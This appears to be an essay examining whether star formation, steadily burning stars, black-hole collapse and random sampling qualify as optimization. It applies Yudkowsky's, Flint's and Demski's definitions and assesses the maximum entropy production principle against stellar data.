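By Jeans's criterion, a core at 10 K with a radius of 0.1 parsecs (about a third of a light year) needs about 4 solar masses to collapse. Roughly 30–50% of a core's mass ends up in stars, so we can follow just the 10^57 or so particles that will make up a star like the Sun. We use an ordering in which denser is better and a baseline in which each particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the core, independently of the others. Shrinking from 0.1 parsecs to the Sun's radius cuts the volume by a factor of about 10^20. Under the baseline, each particle therefore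 has about one chance in 10^20 of being inside the final volume, which corresponds to about 66 bits. The total score for all the particles is about 10^59 bits.

This calculation includes only the particles' positions. It leaves out their velocities, which spread over a much wider range as the gas heats up, and the radiation the gas gives off. *Global statistical entropy and its implications for the main sequences of stars* (Elbaz, 2026) treats that radiation as part of the system, which changes how entropy is calculated.

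The table lists those 10^59 bits alongside the near-zero score the same collapse gets when the baseline includes gravity and cooling. It also lists an intermediate case, in which we know the physics but not which core we are looking at.

| Baseline | Chance of an outcome at least as dense as the star | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Particles spread at random through the core | 1 in 10^20 for each of 10^57 particles | about 10^59 |
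| A random core from the simulations by Offner and colleagues | about 8% | about 3.6 |
| A core already in runaway collapse, with gravity and cooling | close to 1 | close to 0 |

Even the huge figure isn't well defined, because it depends on how long we wait before making the comparison. Without gravity or anything around it to hold it in, a core at 10 K would drift apart over roughly half a million years, and each tenfold increase in its radius would add another 10 bits per particle.

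To apply Yudkowsky's measure, we need to know what would have happened without an optimization process. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests using our beliefs about what happens if we don't act, but a gas cloud doesn't take actions. An earlier attempt to formalize the measure, *mathematical measures of optimization power*, leaves the same problem unsolved. We could imagine that the optimizer's matter is missing, that it is present but idle, or that it never existed, and each choice gives a different baseline. According to the post, choosing a baseline is especially hard for evolution or a forest fire.

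A commenter on that post proposes replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. The author objects that noise isn't neutral, because a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays still. For natural selection, the commenter suggests a more practical test, which is to take all the mutations that occurred in a population and let chance decide which ones the population keeps. The difference in reproductive success between this population and the real one is what selection contributed.

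If we measure evolution against a baseline without selection, it seems only fair to measure a star against a baseline without gravity. Including gravity in the baseline but leaving out natural selection already assumes that evolution optimizes and stars don't. If the baseline included natural selection, we would expect bacteria to become well adapted, and most of the bits of optimization we attribute to evolution would disappear too.

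Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that gravity is more like chemistry than like selection. Chemistry operates in every organism, fit or unfit, and nobody removes it from the baseline to measure evolution. Natural selection isn't an additional force. An experimenter can stop it by giving every variant the same number of offspring, which changes no law of nature, whereas nobody can switch off gravity.

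This is a reasonable argument for treating gravity as background, but it isn't conclusive, because we can stop a collapse, too, without changing the laws of nature. If you warm a core from 10 K to 40 K early enough, its Jeans mass rises eightfold and the gas stays thin. With the warm core as the baseline, the star is again extremely improbable. We have to choose the baseline to fit what we want to know, since one that suits one question about stars can be useless for another.

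Even if we leave gravity out and credit the star with 10^59 bits, far more than the million or so that a small bacterium's genome can hold, the star isn't more intricate than the bacterium. All of its bits come from applying one short rule, "closer to the centre", to each of 10^57 particles, which makes it similar to Ord's string of ten million identical digits. Swapping any two hydrogen nuclei in a star wouldn't affect how it works, whereas swapping two bases in a bacterium's genome can disable a protein that the cell needs.

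### Disturbing a cloud

Flint's definition avoids the baseline problem because it depends on whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance. If the target is for all the gas to end up in stars, a molecular cloud fails even when nothing outside disturbs it, because the first stars to form heat and blow away the gas around them. Once a star of more than 30 solar masses has formed, most of a giant cloud can be gone within 4 million years, according to simulations that Bazzi and colleagues draw on.

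A single core withstands disturbances better, though how much better depends on when they come. Early on, a core contracts and expands as shock waves pass through it. Stirring the gas delays collapse but may not prevent it, because turbulence dies away unless something renews it. Lasting heat is more likely to prevent collapse because it raises the Jeans mass, and so is losing enough gas to leave the core below that mass. In simulations by Offner and colleagues, most cores dispersed before forming a star.

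In those simulations, collapse appeared to be irreversible once the centre reached about a million molecules per cubic centimetre, and from then on it took only about 100,000 years. The exact threshold probably varies with local conditions. Denser gas falls faster, which leaves less time for anything to interfere. By the density at which the simulation inserts a protostar, the free-fall time is only about 400 years.

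Star formation depended only weakly on the strength of the magnetic field. Offner and colleagues simulated the same cloud three times, varying its initial magnetic energy by a factor of 100. Stars formed in all three runs, but the share of gas that ended up in them fell from about 9% with the weakest field to 5% with the strongest.

A collapsing core therefore passes Flint's test over part of its history, and only if the target is broad. The cores that eventually formed stars had split or merged between two and three times on average, which kept changing the amount of gas available to each star. Gravity could still form a star from the remaining gas, but it did not restore the core's earlier mass.

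## A star that burns steadily

Once its centre is hot enough to fuse hydrogen into helium, a new star changes very little for most of its life. Astronomers call a star in this phase a main-sequence star, and the Sun has been one for about 4.6 billion years. A main-sequence star recovers from nearly every disturbance it is likely to undergo, whereas a collapsing core recovers only during part of its history. The star recovers because a ball of gas under its own gravity responds to heat in an unusual way.

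### How fusion keeps itself in check

At every depth in the Sun, the pressure of the hot gas holds up the weight of the layers above. Without that pressure, the Sun would fall in on itself in about half an hour. Any mismatch between pressure and gravity makes the star swell or shrink until they match again. For the Sun to shine at a steady rate, fusion in the core also has to replace the energy that leaves the surface as light.

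The virial theorem connects these two balances. For a ball of ordinary gas at rest under its own gravity, it relates the gas's heat energy K to its gravitational energy U:

2K + U = 0

U is negative because pulling the gas apart takes energy. The same factor of two appears in Jeans's condition for collapse. The star's total energy is K + U, which by the theorem equals −K, so if the star loses one unit of energy, K must rise by one unit. The star contracts and releases two units of gravitational energy, of which one escapes as light and the other heats the gas. A star therefore gets hotter when it loses energy and cooler when it gains energy, which physicists call negative heat capacity.

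If fusion in the core runs slightly too fast, the core gains heat faster than it loses it. Its pressure rises and it expands, lifting the layers above it. The expansion takes about two units of energy for every unit of extra heat, and the second unit comes from heat the gas already had. This leaves the core cooler and less dense, so fusion slows down. If fusion runs too slowly, the core contracts and warms up until the rate recovers.

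A small change in temperature is enough for this, because fusion is very sensitive to it. Protons repel one another, and only the fastest get close enough to fuse. Most of the Sun's energy comes from the proton-proton chain, a series of reactions that builds a helium nucleus out of four protons. At the temperature of the Sun's core, about 15.7 million K, the energy it releases in each cubic metre is roughly proportional to

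ρ²T⁴

where ρ is the density and T is the temperature. A 1% rise in temperature speeds up the reaction by about 4%. *Entropy Production of Main-Sequence Stars* (2015) gives powers of 4 to 8 for this chain, depending on conditions, and 15 to 16 for the cycle involving carbon, nitrogen and oxygen that dominates in heavier stars.

Because the burning is steady, we can estimate how long it lasts by dividing the available energy by the rate at which the star radiates it:

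lifetime ≈ 0.007 × 0.1 × Mc²/L

Here M is the star's mass, c is the speed of light and L is the luminosity, or the energy radiated per second. Fusion turns about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy, and only about a tenth of the star's mass gets hot enough to fuse during this phase. The Sun has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kg and a luminosity of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so the formula gives it a lifetime of about 10 billion years. Luminosity rises roughly as the 3.5th power of mass, so a star of ten solar masses lasts about 30 million years.

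### When the feedback fails

The feedback works only if heating the gas raises its pressure. In about 5 billion years, the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core, and the helium left behind will contract until its electrons are extremely close together. At such densities, most of the pressure arises because no two electrons can occupy the same quantum state. Physicists call such matter degenerate, and its pressure depends on density and hardly at all on temperature.

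At about 100 million K, the helium starts to fuse into carbon, at a rate that rises as roughly the 40th power of temperature. The heat from fusion raises the core's temperature but doesn't make the core expand and cool. A 1% rise in temperature speeds up fusion by almost 50%, which adds more heat and speeds up fusion further. For a short time, the core releases energy at billions of times the Sun's present rate. Astronomers call this the helium flash, and it happens in stars of up to about two solar masses.

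Hardly any of this energy reaches the surface, because it goes into expanding the core. The runaway stops once the core is so hot that ordinary gas pressure takes over again, and the star then burns helium steadily. White dwarfs, the remains of stars like the Sun, are degenerate almost all the way through, and a similar runaway in their carbon can blow the whole star apart. A star therefore needs gas that expands when heated, as well as fuel and gravity, to burn steadily.

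### Is a star a thermostat?

A main-sequence star passes Flint's test more clearly than a collapsing core does. Its target is the state in which fusion replaces exactly the energy the surface radiates, and a star of a given mass and composition usually has only one such state. The star returns to that state if something squeezes, heats or stirs it, although a change in its heat content can take millions of years to even out. It also meets Heylighen's stricter condition, which the ball did not, because it can hold this state only while energy flows through it.

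The target balance shifts as helium builds up in the core. The Sun was about 30% fainter when it formed than it is now, and eventually its fuel will run out. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint accepts that every optimizing system eventually stops working, and suggests either setting a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. The Sun qualifies as an optimizing system if the limit is a few billion years.

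A star's robustness is also limited. If it loses a tenth of its mass, it settles into the equilibrium for its new mass and doesn't regain what it lost. It can't be retargeted by a microscopic change either, because its steady state changes only if its mass or composition does. A house thermostat, by contrast, will hold a new temperature after a slight turn of its dial.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* offers a more useful way to compare the two. Demski argues that people use "optimization" for two kinds of process. Selection generates many candidates, evaluates each one, and keeps the better ones. The simplest example is a filter, which does this only once. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the process. Control steers a single course of events. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try a thousand routes and keep the best, so it has to correct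 its course using what its sensors detect in flight.

If a star optimizes at all, it does so by control rather than selection, because it never produces a set of possible stars or core temperatures from which to keep the best.

Demski orders some examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no useful sensors or moving parts. A thermostat has a sensor, a way of acting and a rule that connects them. Plants resemble very complicated thermostats, and some guided missiles add a simple model of where the target is. Chess programs search through possible moves before making one, so they use selection inside a controller. He allows that something can belong with the thermostats even if no part of it represents the temperature it holds.

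A star doesn't have separate parts for sensing and acting, since the same gas gets hot, expands and fuses more slowly. Some electric heaters work similarly. They contain a ceramic whose resistance rises steeply above a certain temperature, so less current flows as it heats up, and its temperature stays steady without a sensor or a switch. Manufacturers call these heaters self-regulating, and it would be odd to deny that a star regulates itself in the same sense.

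Neither a star nor a ceramic heater has a separate temperature signal that can be wrong. Holding a match near a thermostat's sensor switches off the heating even if the room is cold, but a star's core has no such sensor to give a false reading. The thermostat's separate signal also makes it easy to reset. A star is a controller in a weaker sense than a thermostat, above a bottle cap and roughly level with a ceramic heater.

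The distinction also helps to explain why it's so hard to give a star a score in bits. With selection, you can compare the winner with the candidates that lost. A controller follows only one path, so, as Demski points out, we have to imagine the alternatives, and there may be no correct way to do that. A degenerate core is a natural comparison for a star, since it also has fuel and gravity but lacks the feedback. Billions of years of steady burning are remarkable compared with what happens in a degenerate core, but we should expect them if we compare the star with other balls of ordinary gas.

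### The claim that stars maximize entropy production

Tyler argued in 2008 that stars are optimization processes because they maximize entropy production, citing the physicist Roderick Dewar. His argument concerns how fast entropy rises rather than temperature control, and it's separate from the question of whether a state of maximum total entropy can be a target.

Heat flowing at a rate h from something at temperature T₁ to something colder at T₂ produces entropy at the rate h(1/T₂ − 1/T₁). The maximum entropy production principle states that if a system kept away from equilibrium by an outside supply, such as sunlight, has several possible steady states, it will be found in the one that produces entropy fastest. Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production* (2003), illustrates this with a planet made of two boxes. Sunlight warms the equatorial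 box, some heat flows from there to the polar box, and both radiate into space.

The energy budget balances for any heat flow between zero and half the incoming sunlight. Neither extreme produces entropy, because at zero no heat moves between the boxes and at half the boxes are equally warm. Entropy production peaks when the flow is about 20% of the sunlight, and the principle predicts that the planet will settle there. Dewar cites studies in which such predictions came close to the real heat flows on Earth, and others that found support for the principle on Mars and on Saturn's moon Titan.

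The word "maximum" therefore refers only to the steady states that the constraints allow. Other systems could produce entropy faster. Elbaz, for example, calculates that a human body produces about 200,000 times as much entropy per kilogram per second as the Sun.

This is a problem for Tyler's claim because a star seems to have very few possible steady states. For a given mass and composition, the standard equations of stellar structure fix the luminosity and surface temperature almost completely. The planet's heat flow could vary only because the two-box model left out the winds and currents that carry the heat.

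Whether a steadily burning star maximizes entropy production also depends on whether we measure the total rate or the rate per unit volume. A star produces entropy at a rate proportional to its luminosity divided by its surface temperature. Near the end of its time as a red giant, the Sun will be roughly 2,000 times as bright as now, with a surface at about 3,000 K. Its total entropy production will then be nearly 4,000 times higher than today, which counts against the idea that stars on the main sequence maximize the total. But the Sun will also be so much larger that its entropy production per cubic metre will be about a thousand times lower.

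### Measuring the stars

Leonid Martyushev, a physicist who has long worked on the principle, and Sergey Zubarev chose to measure entropy production per unit volume. In *Entropy Production of Stars* (2015), they calculated the temperatures (T) and luminosities (L) of stars in 15 clusters from their measured colours and brightnesses. They assumed that each star radiates like a perfect black body and is in a steady state, so the entropy leaving in its light, 4L/3T, equals the entropy produced inside it. They then divided this by the star's volume to get an average for the whole star.

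Martyushev and Zubarev's sample included 10,017 main-sequence stars. For 95% of them, entropy production per unit volume was between 0.5 and 2.2 times the Sun's, a range about 200 times narrower than that for total entropy production. Giants and supergiants had lower values per unit volume, and they live for a shorter time. Martyushev and Zubarev think this may fit the idea that higher entropy production makes a state more stable, but they say they can't tell from their data whether main-sequence stars are at a maximum, a minimum or neither.

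Three years later, they turned the pattern into a prediction. Martyushev and Zubarev (2018), in *Entropy Production and Luminosity-Effective Temperature Relation for Main-Sequence Stars*, start from the idea that systems can exist side by side for a long time only if their local entropy production is equal. They assume that every main-sequence star has the Sun's value. Entropy production per unit volume is proportional to T⁵/√L, so if it is constant, luminosity must rise as the tenth power of surface temperature:

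L/L☉ = (T/T☉)¹⁰

L☉ and T☉ are the Sun's values. Textbook approximations give powers between 4.1 and 8.7, depending on the type of fusion and on how easily light passes through the gas. Martyushev and Zubarev compared these formulas with 7,636 stars and found that their own fits at least as well overall, and better for the coolest and hottest stars. But the uncertainties are large. For stars between 10,000 and 14,500 K, the error in entropy production per unit volume could reach 91%, and they left out hotter stars.

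A good fit would be impressive for such a short derivation, but it would show only that the stars are equal, not that any of them is at a maximum. The formula would look the same if every star produced half as much entropy as it could. The reason for expecting equality is also weak, because most stars in a cluster are too far apart to affect how the others burn.

Ordinary stellar physics already accounts for much of the pattern. *Entropy Production of Main-Sequence Stars*, the pair's first study of the subject, explains that heavier stars have hotter but less dense cores, and that these differences largely cancel out. Detailed stellar models, which don't assume that stars maximize anything, agreed with that explanation.

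Elbaz (2026) calculates that main-sequence stars of very different masses produce almost the same entropy per kilogram over their lives. In this calculation, each photon that a star emits adds a fixed amount of entropy, about 3.6 times Boltzmann's constant. A heavy star emits more photons per kilogram each second than a light one, but it lives for a shorter time and gets fewer photons out of the same energy, because its light is bluer. These effects nearly cancel. Elbaz interprets the result as convergence on a universal value, arguing that processes that produce more entropy are more probable.

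The near-equality isn't very surprising, since every star gets the same energy from a kilogram of hydrogen. In Elbaz's simplified version, the cancellation is exact only because lifetime falls as the square of mass. With the lifetime formula given earlier, lifetime would fall as the 2.5th power of mass, and a star ten times heavier would produce about a third as much entropy per kilogram. The more detailed calculation, which uses lifetimes from stellar models, still gives nearly the same entropy per kilogram across masses, probably because heavier stars burn a larger share of their hydrogen.

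The two regularities also don't fit together well. Elbaz's scaling laws imply that luminosity rises as the seventh power of temperature, whereas Martyushev and Zubarev's argument requires the tenth. Elbaz describes the wider argument, that entropy favours the formation of structures such as stars, as a confirmation after the fact, not a way to predict what matter will do.

### Objections to the principle

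Dewar tried to derive the principle by counting the microscopic histories that could produce each large-scale behaviour, reasoning that the behaviour with the most histories is the most likely. Several physicists criticized this derivation. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (Bruers, 2007) concludes that, close to equilibrium, the 2003 derivation leads to minimum entropy production instead. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) argues that the analysis underlying Dewar's results has a fundamental problem.

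Dewar published a second derivation of the maximum entropy production principle in 2005. In *Comments on a derivation and application of the “maximum entropy production” principle* (2007), Grinstein and Linsker showed that it relies on an approximation that is good only for flows close to the average. Dewar applied this approximation to both a flow and its reverse, which can both be close to the average only if the average is nearly zero, so the proof fails far from equilibrium. Grinstein and Linsker left open whether a principle of this kind might still hold there. *Fact-Checking Ziegler’s Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime* (2013) also describes the existing derivations as shaky and their range of application as unclear.

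Another difficulty is deciding which entropy to count. Dewar's climate calculation leaves out the entropy produced when sunlight turns into heat. If we include radiation in the two-box planet, entropy production peaks when the poles are as warm as the equator, which is wrong for the Earth. Dewar replies that the derivation applies to matter and treats radiation as a fixed condition. But the studies of stars calculate entropy production from the light that leaves the surface, so success with climates doesn't automatically extend to stars.

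Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, answer the critics mainly by narrowing the principle. They say that it applies at each point in a system, not to totals over space or time, and that it holds only if the processes influence one another. A set of independent chemical reactions is therefore not a counterexample. They think the principle worked with totals for the Earth's climate because heat flow there depends almost linearly on the temperature differences driving it.

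This defence makes the stellar results harder to use. An average over a whole star is a kind of total, and Martyushev and Zubarev found that the relation in stars isn't linear. Under the rules Martyushev helped write, the principle may give wrong answers for such averages.

Critics also doubt that anyone could refute the principle. Dewar says that a failed prediction reveals a constraint the calculation left out, which makes the principle more like a method of guessing than a law of nature. Martyushev and Seleznev disagree, and propose measuring a system when it can switch between two patterns of behaviour. If it usually switched to the pattern with the lower entropy production, they would accept that the principle is false. Martyushev (2021), in *Maximum entropy production principle*, still describes the principle as extremely effective for many problems.

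### Whether an extremum law would make a star an optimizer

If physicists proved that main-sequence stars maximize entropy production per unit volume, the ordering would be simple and not chosen after seeing the result. But planets have an ordering of this kind too, since their paths usually minimize the action. Martyushev and Seleznev make the same comparison when they defend the maximum entropy production principle against the objection that a system with fixed laws has no room for another one. They point out that the principle of least action proved extremely fruitful even though Newton's laws already determined the motion. This is a good reason to study extremum laws, but not to think that whatever obeys one is optimizing.

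On Yudkowsky's criterion, the law of maximum entropy production would have to predict something that a purely mechanical description misses. It might do so for convection, the churning of hot gas inside a star. Most stellar models describe convection with a number that astronomers adjust until the model matches the Sun. If the law gave the right number for other stars as well, the case for calling stars optimizers would be stronger, at least until somebody could simulate convection in full.

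The law would still not describe how a star recovers from a disturbance. A lasting surge in fusion would make the star brighter and raise its entropy production, but the core expands and cools until the surge ends. This feedback would return the star to its balance point whether or not entropy production was highest there. Defenders of the principle can fairly reply that it ranks only steady states, and a surge isn't one, but that leaves the recovery unexplained. Flint's definition already counts the star as an optimizing system with the balance point as its target, so Tyler could be right that stars optimize even if he is wrong about what they optimize for.

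## Collapse into a black hole

When a star runs out of fuel, it can no longer balance gravity, and what is left contracts. Whether the contraction stops depends mainly on mass. In a white dwarf, it stops because electrons move faster the more tightly they are packed, even at absolute zero. While they are slow compared with light, their total energy grows as 1/R² as the radius R shrinks. The energy released by gravity grows only as 1/R, so at some radius further shrinking would require more energy than it releases. In a heavier white dwarf, the electrons move at close to the speed of light and their energy also grows only as 1/R, so the outcome depends on mass alone. Above about 1.4 solar masses, the Chandrasekhar limit, gravity is stronger at every radius.

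Crossing this limit doesn't always produce a black hole, because a white dwarf made of carbon and oxygen usually blows itself apart first. The iron core of a massive star has no fuel left to explode. It collapses until its protons and electrons combine into neutrons, and it may then settle as a neutron star with a radius of about 12 km.

Neutron stars have a mass limit too, but it is less certain because no laboratory can reproduce such dense, cold matter. *Maximal mass of neutron stars constrained by neutron star observations* (Kasza and Wolf, 2026) puts it at 2.2–2.3 solar masses. The heaviest neutron star compared in *PSR J0952-0607* (Romani, Beleznay and colleagues, 2025) has a mass of 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses, which is consistent with that estimate. Above the limit, no known source of pressure can stop the collapse.

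Astronomers may have watched a star collapse into a black hole. The star, of 12–13 solar masses in the Andromeda galaxy, disappeared from visible light between 2014 and 2018, and *Fading into darkness* (2026) argues that it collapsed with only a weak ejection of gas. Soker (2026) disputes this in *The failed failed-supernova scenario of M31-2014-DS1* and expects the star to reappear within several years.

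### Runaway collapse in star clusters

A cluster of stars can also lack a resting point. In 1962 the Soviet astronomer Vadim Antonov studied particles that attract one another by gravity inside a spherical box, with a fixed total energy. He looked for the arrangement with the most entropy, which should be the equilibrium. As Lynden-Bell (1998), in *Negative Specific Heat in Astronomy, Physics and Chemistry*, recounts, Antonov found that there is no equilibrium at all if the radius of the box is greater than

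0.335 GM²/(−E)

Here M is the total mass and E is the total energy, which is negative for particles that gravity holds together. At this radius, the centre is 709 times as dense as the edge.

Lynden-Bell found it strange that the trouble came from a box that was too large rather than too small, and he and Roger Wood explained why in 1968. The core of the cluster has negative heat capacity, like a star, so it gets hotter as it loses heat. The outer part, which the wall holds in, gets hotter as it gains heat. If the outer part warms faster than the core, their temperatures meet and heat stops flowing. But if the outer part is too large, it warms too slowly, and the core keeps losing heat and getting hotter and denser. Astronomers call this the gravothermal catastrophe.

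Core collapse doesn't turn a star cluster into a black hole, because the core loses stars as it shrinks. Lynden-Bell calculates that for the core's stars to speed up from 300 km/s to the speed of light, its mass would have to fall by a factor of 2 × 10²¹, leaving much less than one star. Long before that, some stars form close pairs, which give energy to the other stars. The core then expands and cools, and it may later start to collapse again.

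The cluster's states can therefore be ordered by how dense they are at the centre, but Antonov's model has no final state that could serve as the target in Flint's definition.

### One simple object, very many states

A black hole looks like a much better target. According to the no-hair theorem, black holes that have settled down can differ only in mass, spin and electric charge. A collapsing ball of hydrogen and a collapsing ball of iron would leave identical black holes if these three values matched. Collapse therefore takes a huge variety of bodies to a tiny set of outwardly distinguishable states.

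Counting microscopic states gives the opposite answer. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can see from outside: it is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of that number. In the early 1970s the physicist Jacob Bekenstein noticed that if black holes had no entropy, you could destroy entropy by throwing a cup of tea into one. Stephen Hawking had just proved that, without quantum effects, the area of a black hole's surface, or horizon, can never decrease. Bekenstein proposed that a black hole's entropy is proportional to this area, and Hawking later worked out the exact factor:

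S = kc³A/4Għ

A is the area of the horizon and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A black hole that doesn't spin has a radius of 2GM/c², so its area is 16πG²M²/c⁴, and the formula becomes

S/k = 4πGM²/ħc

A black hole with the mass of the Sun, 2 × 10³⁰ kg, has a radius of about 3 km and an entropy S/k of about 10⁷⁷. The Sun's S/k is about 10⁵⁸, according to the University of Mississippi's *Black-Hole Entropy*. *Quantum aspects of black holes* gives 10⁵⁷, but this tenfold difference is small compared with the gap between the Sun and the black hole.

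If this entropy counts states in the usual way, a black hole with the Sun's mass has about e^(10⁷⁷) states. *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (Witten, 2024) says that physicists have only a murky understanding of what these states are, except in a special theoretical case. *Black Hole Entropy is Thermodynamic Entropy* (2019) says that much of the literature no longer distinguishes entropy as a count of states from entropy as a quantity that governs heat and work. The count is therefore an inference, though most physicists accept it.

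The two descriptions are compatible. Witten compares a black hole to water just poured into a glass. The water sloshes in a complicated way, then settles until a few numbers describe everything visible about it, though its molecules can still be in any of an enormous number of arrangements.

But the two descriptions give very different scores on Yudkowsky's measure. In the baseline that gave a star 66 bits per particle, the particles are scattered at random through a gas core. Against that baseline, squeezing them into a radius of 3 km scores about 120 bits per particle, or 10⁵⁹ bits in total. If the baseline instead makes every microscopic state with the same energy equally likely, the score is practically zero, because almost all of those states are black holes.

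### How collapse makes order without breaking the second law

Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy doesn't decrease. A cloud that contracts into a compact ball can seem to break this law, because a gas in a box spreads out evenly and we usually think of that as an increase in disorder. The cloud usually does lose entropy as it contracts, but its surroundings gain more than it loses. Another common explanation is that gravity makes clumped matter higher in entropy than spread-out matter. In *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2009) quotes several well-known writers who say this and argues that it is usually wrong.

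We can check this with a simple gas. Up to a constant, the entropy of each particle is

S/k = 3 ln R + (3/2) ln T

where R is the radius of the cloud and T is its temperature. If a cloud in balance shrinks to half its radius, the virial theorem says that its temperature doubles. The smaller volume lowers the entropy by 2.08k per particle and the higher temperature raises it by 1.04k, so each particle loses 1.04k overall. The cloud also has to give off heat to shrink. If that heat left at the gas's own temperature, it would carry away exactly 1.04k per particle, and total entropy would stay the same. In a real star, the heat leaves from a surface much cooler than the interior, so it carries away more entropy than the gas loses.

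In *Entropy of gravitationally collapsing matter in FRW universe models*, Amarzguioui and Gron study the beginning of a collapse and keep the released heat in the gas. Their finding that the gas gains entropy seems to conflict with Wallace's account, but he also allows for a gain at that stage. In his model, a cloud that starts at absolute zero gains entropy until it has shrunk to half its original radius. After that, it can shrink further only by giving off heat.

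Black holes are an exception. Wallace imagines two or three solar masses of iron collapsing in a box 100 light years wide. He estimates that once the iron has become a cold neutron star, its entropy is about 10²⁹ joules per kelvin, while the radiation it gave off has about 10⁴⁵. If a little more matter then pushes the star over its mass limit, it becomes a black hole. Wallace gives a much higher figure for the hole's entropy, but the formula above gives about 10⁵⁵ joules per kelvin, ten billion times that of the radiation. The hole therefore holds nearly all the entropy in the box. It is also colder than the radiation, so it slowly absorbs the radiation.

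*Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) points out that nobody knows how to calculate the entropy of a gravitational field in general. Wallace thinks this gap matters very little outside black holes, because in ordinary collapse we can treat gravity as a force between particles. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) recommends his account and rejects the claim that the entropy of a gravitating system is infinite or undefined.

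### Can maximum entropy be a target?

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint gives a more precise reason than Tyler's opponents did for excluding cases like gas filling a box. He argues that the whole universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system with maximum entropy as its target. Nearly all possible configurations already have close to maximum entropy, so the target is almost as large as the basin.

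For example, suppose a box holds 100 molecules and the target is to have between 40 and 60 in the left half. About 96% of arrangements meet this condition, so reaching the target scores about 0.05 bits. With a realistic number of molecules, the score would be far closer to zero.

Flint describes the maximum-entropy state as a nearly uniform gas, but this ignores gravity. If enough matter is in a limited region, a black hole has far more entropy than a gas. In endless empty space, the black hole would eventually evaporate into radiation with even more entropy. His argument still holds, because whichever kind of state has the most entropy makes up nearly all possible states.

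A commenter on the essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that a system is a strong optimizer if it gets nearly everything in its basin into the target, whatever the relative sizes of the two sets. She is right that reliability matters, since a process that reached a tiny target once in a thousand attempts would be a poor optimizer. But reliability means little if the target covers nearly the whole basin. Shaking the box of molecules at random would still leave it in the target 96% of the time.

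Another problem with Flint's argument is that it would also exclude the ball in the valley. When a 1 kg ball comes down 50 metres and stops, it leaves about 490 joules of heat in its surroundings. At 300 K, this raises their entropy by 1.6 joules per kelvin, or about 10²³k. The microscopic states with the ball at the bottom therefore outnumber those with the ball at its starting height by a factor of about e^(10²³). The bottom of the valley is also an enormous target if we count every state of the ball, the ground and the air.

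Flint can call the ball's target small only because he counts the ball's possible positions and leaves out the heat. We can describe the gas in the same way, by its density in each part of the box. Uniform density is then one of very many possible patterns, and the gas returns to it after a disturbance. By that standard, Tyler's gas is an optimizing system, and so is matter collapsing into a black hole.

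No isolated system meets Flint's definition of optimization if its states are counted exactly. The laws of physics never turn two different exact states of such a system into the same state, so a set of starting states can't shrink into a smaller set. Anyone who applies the definition to an isolated system therefore has to leave out some details, and whether a move toward maximum entropy counts as optimization depends on which ones.

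### Where the entropy goes

Yudkowsky makes this choice explicit in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he imagines a switch that will either save or destroy the world, and you don't know which way it is set. You can force it into the safe position, but the second law requires you to put at least one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps by sending a photon of waste heat into space. You care about the switch and not about the photon, so by your ranking the world has improved. In his view, optimization moves entropy out of variables that someone cares about and into variables that nobody cares about. If a ranking didn't distinguish between these variables, the second law would make optimization impossible.

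A star fits this pattern if we replace "cares about" with an ordering such as "denser is better", since the gas loses entropy and the radiation gains it. But water freezing on a cold night also loses entropy to its surroundings, so the pattern is necessary for optimization but not sufficient. In a black hole, most of the entropy is in the details that mass, spin and charge leave out, not in the surroundings.

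The ordering "more total entropy is better" can't fit the pattern, because it covers every variable and leaves none to absorb the waste. Total entropy can also rise without any steering.

Tyler could reply that a state can be common among all possibilities and yet very hard to reach. Wallace gives the example of hydrogen and oxygen, which would have more entropy as water but can stay mixed indefinitely without a spark. He sees gravity as a similar catalyst for fusion. By his estimate, a cold cloud of hydrogen without gravity would take at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years to fuse into helium, whereas a star burns the hydrogen in its core in about 10¹⁰ years. If the baseline is what the cloud would do without gravity in the time available, the higher-entropy state is extremely improbable, so reaching it gets a high score.

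This argument is better than the one about gas in a box, but it still depends on leaving gravity out of the baseline. It also doesn't show that stars optimize for maximum entropy. The Sun would have about 10¹⁹ times as much entropy if it became a black hole, but it is too light to collapse that far. It will end as a white dwarf, much as a ball rolling down a slope can stop against a boulder halfway.

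## One round of selection against many: random RNA and Dawkins's phrase program

A ball, a star and a collapsing core all reach an improbable state by moving towards it. Selection, in Demski's sense, reaches one by keeping the best of many candidates. The commenter who called stars products of strong selection was relying on this sense. A single round of such selection has a simple limit.

### The limit on a single round

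Suppose you draw N samples independently from the baseline and keep the best. On average, one sample in N falls within the top 1/N of the baseline, so the best of them usually ranks at about that level. By Yudkowsky's formula, it is worth about

log₂ N

bits. Luck can add a little to this. The chance of beating the limit by k bits is about 1 in 2^k, so you would get ten extra bits about once in a thousand attempts.

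| What you choose from | Number of samples | Bits of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion samples of anything | 10^12 | 40 |
| Molecules in a large pool of random RNA | 10^15 | 50 |
| Stars in the observable universe | 10^22 to 10^24 | 73 to 80 |
| Atoms in the observable universe | about 10^80 | about 266 |
| The same atoms, with a new draw every second since the Big Bang | about 10^98 | about 324 |

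Estimates of the number of stars vary, but inspecting every star and picking the best by any ranking would yield at most about 80 bits, enough to specify 17 characters of text. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that nobody should expect blind sampling to produce 1,000 bits of functional complexity anywhere in the universe. Even the last row of the table, which makes very generous assumptions, falls far short of that.

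The limit applies only to choosing among independent samples. The ball in the valley scored 20 bits in one try, rather than a million, because the slope moved it.

### Functional information

In 2003 the biochemist Jack Szostak proposed a measure of how rare useful molecules are among random ones. He called it functional information:

functional information = log₂(1/F)

Here F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at or above a given level. This is Yudkowsky's formula with configurations ordered by how well they perform the function, and with a baseline in which every configuration is equally likely.

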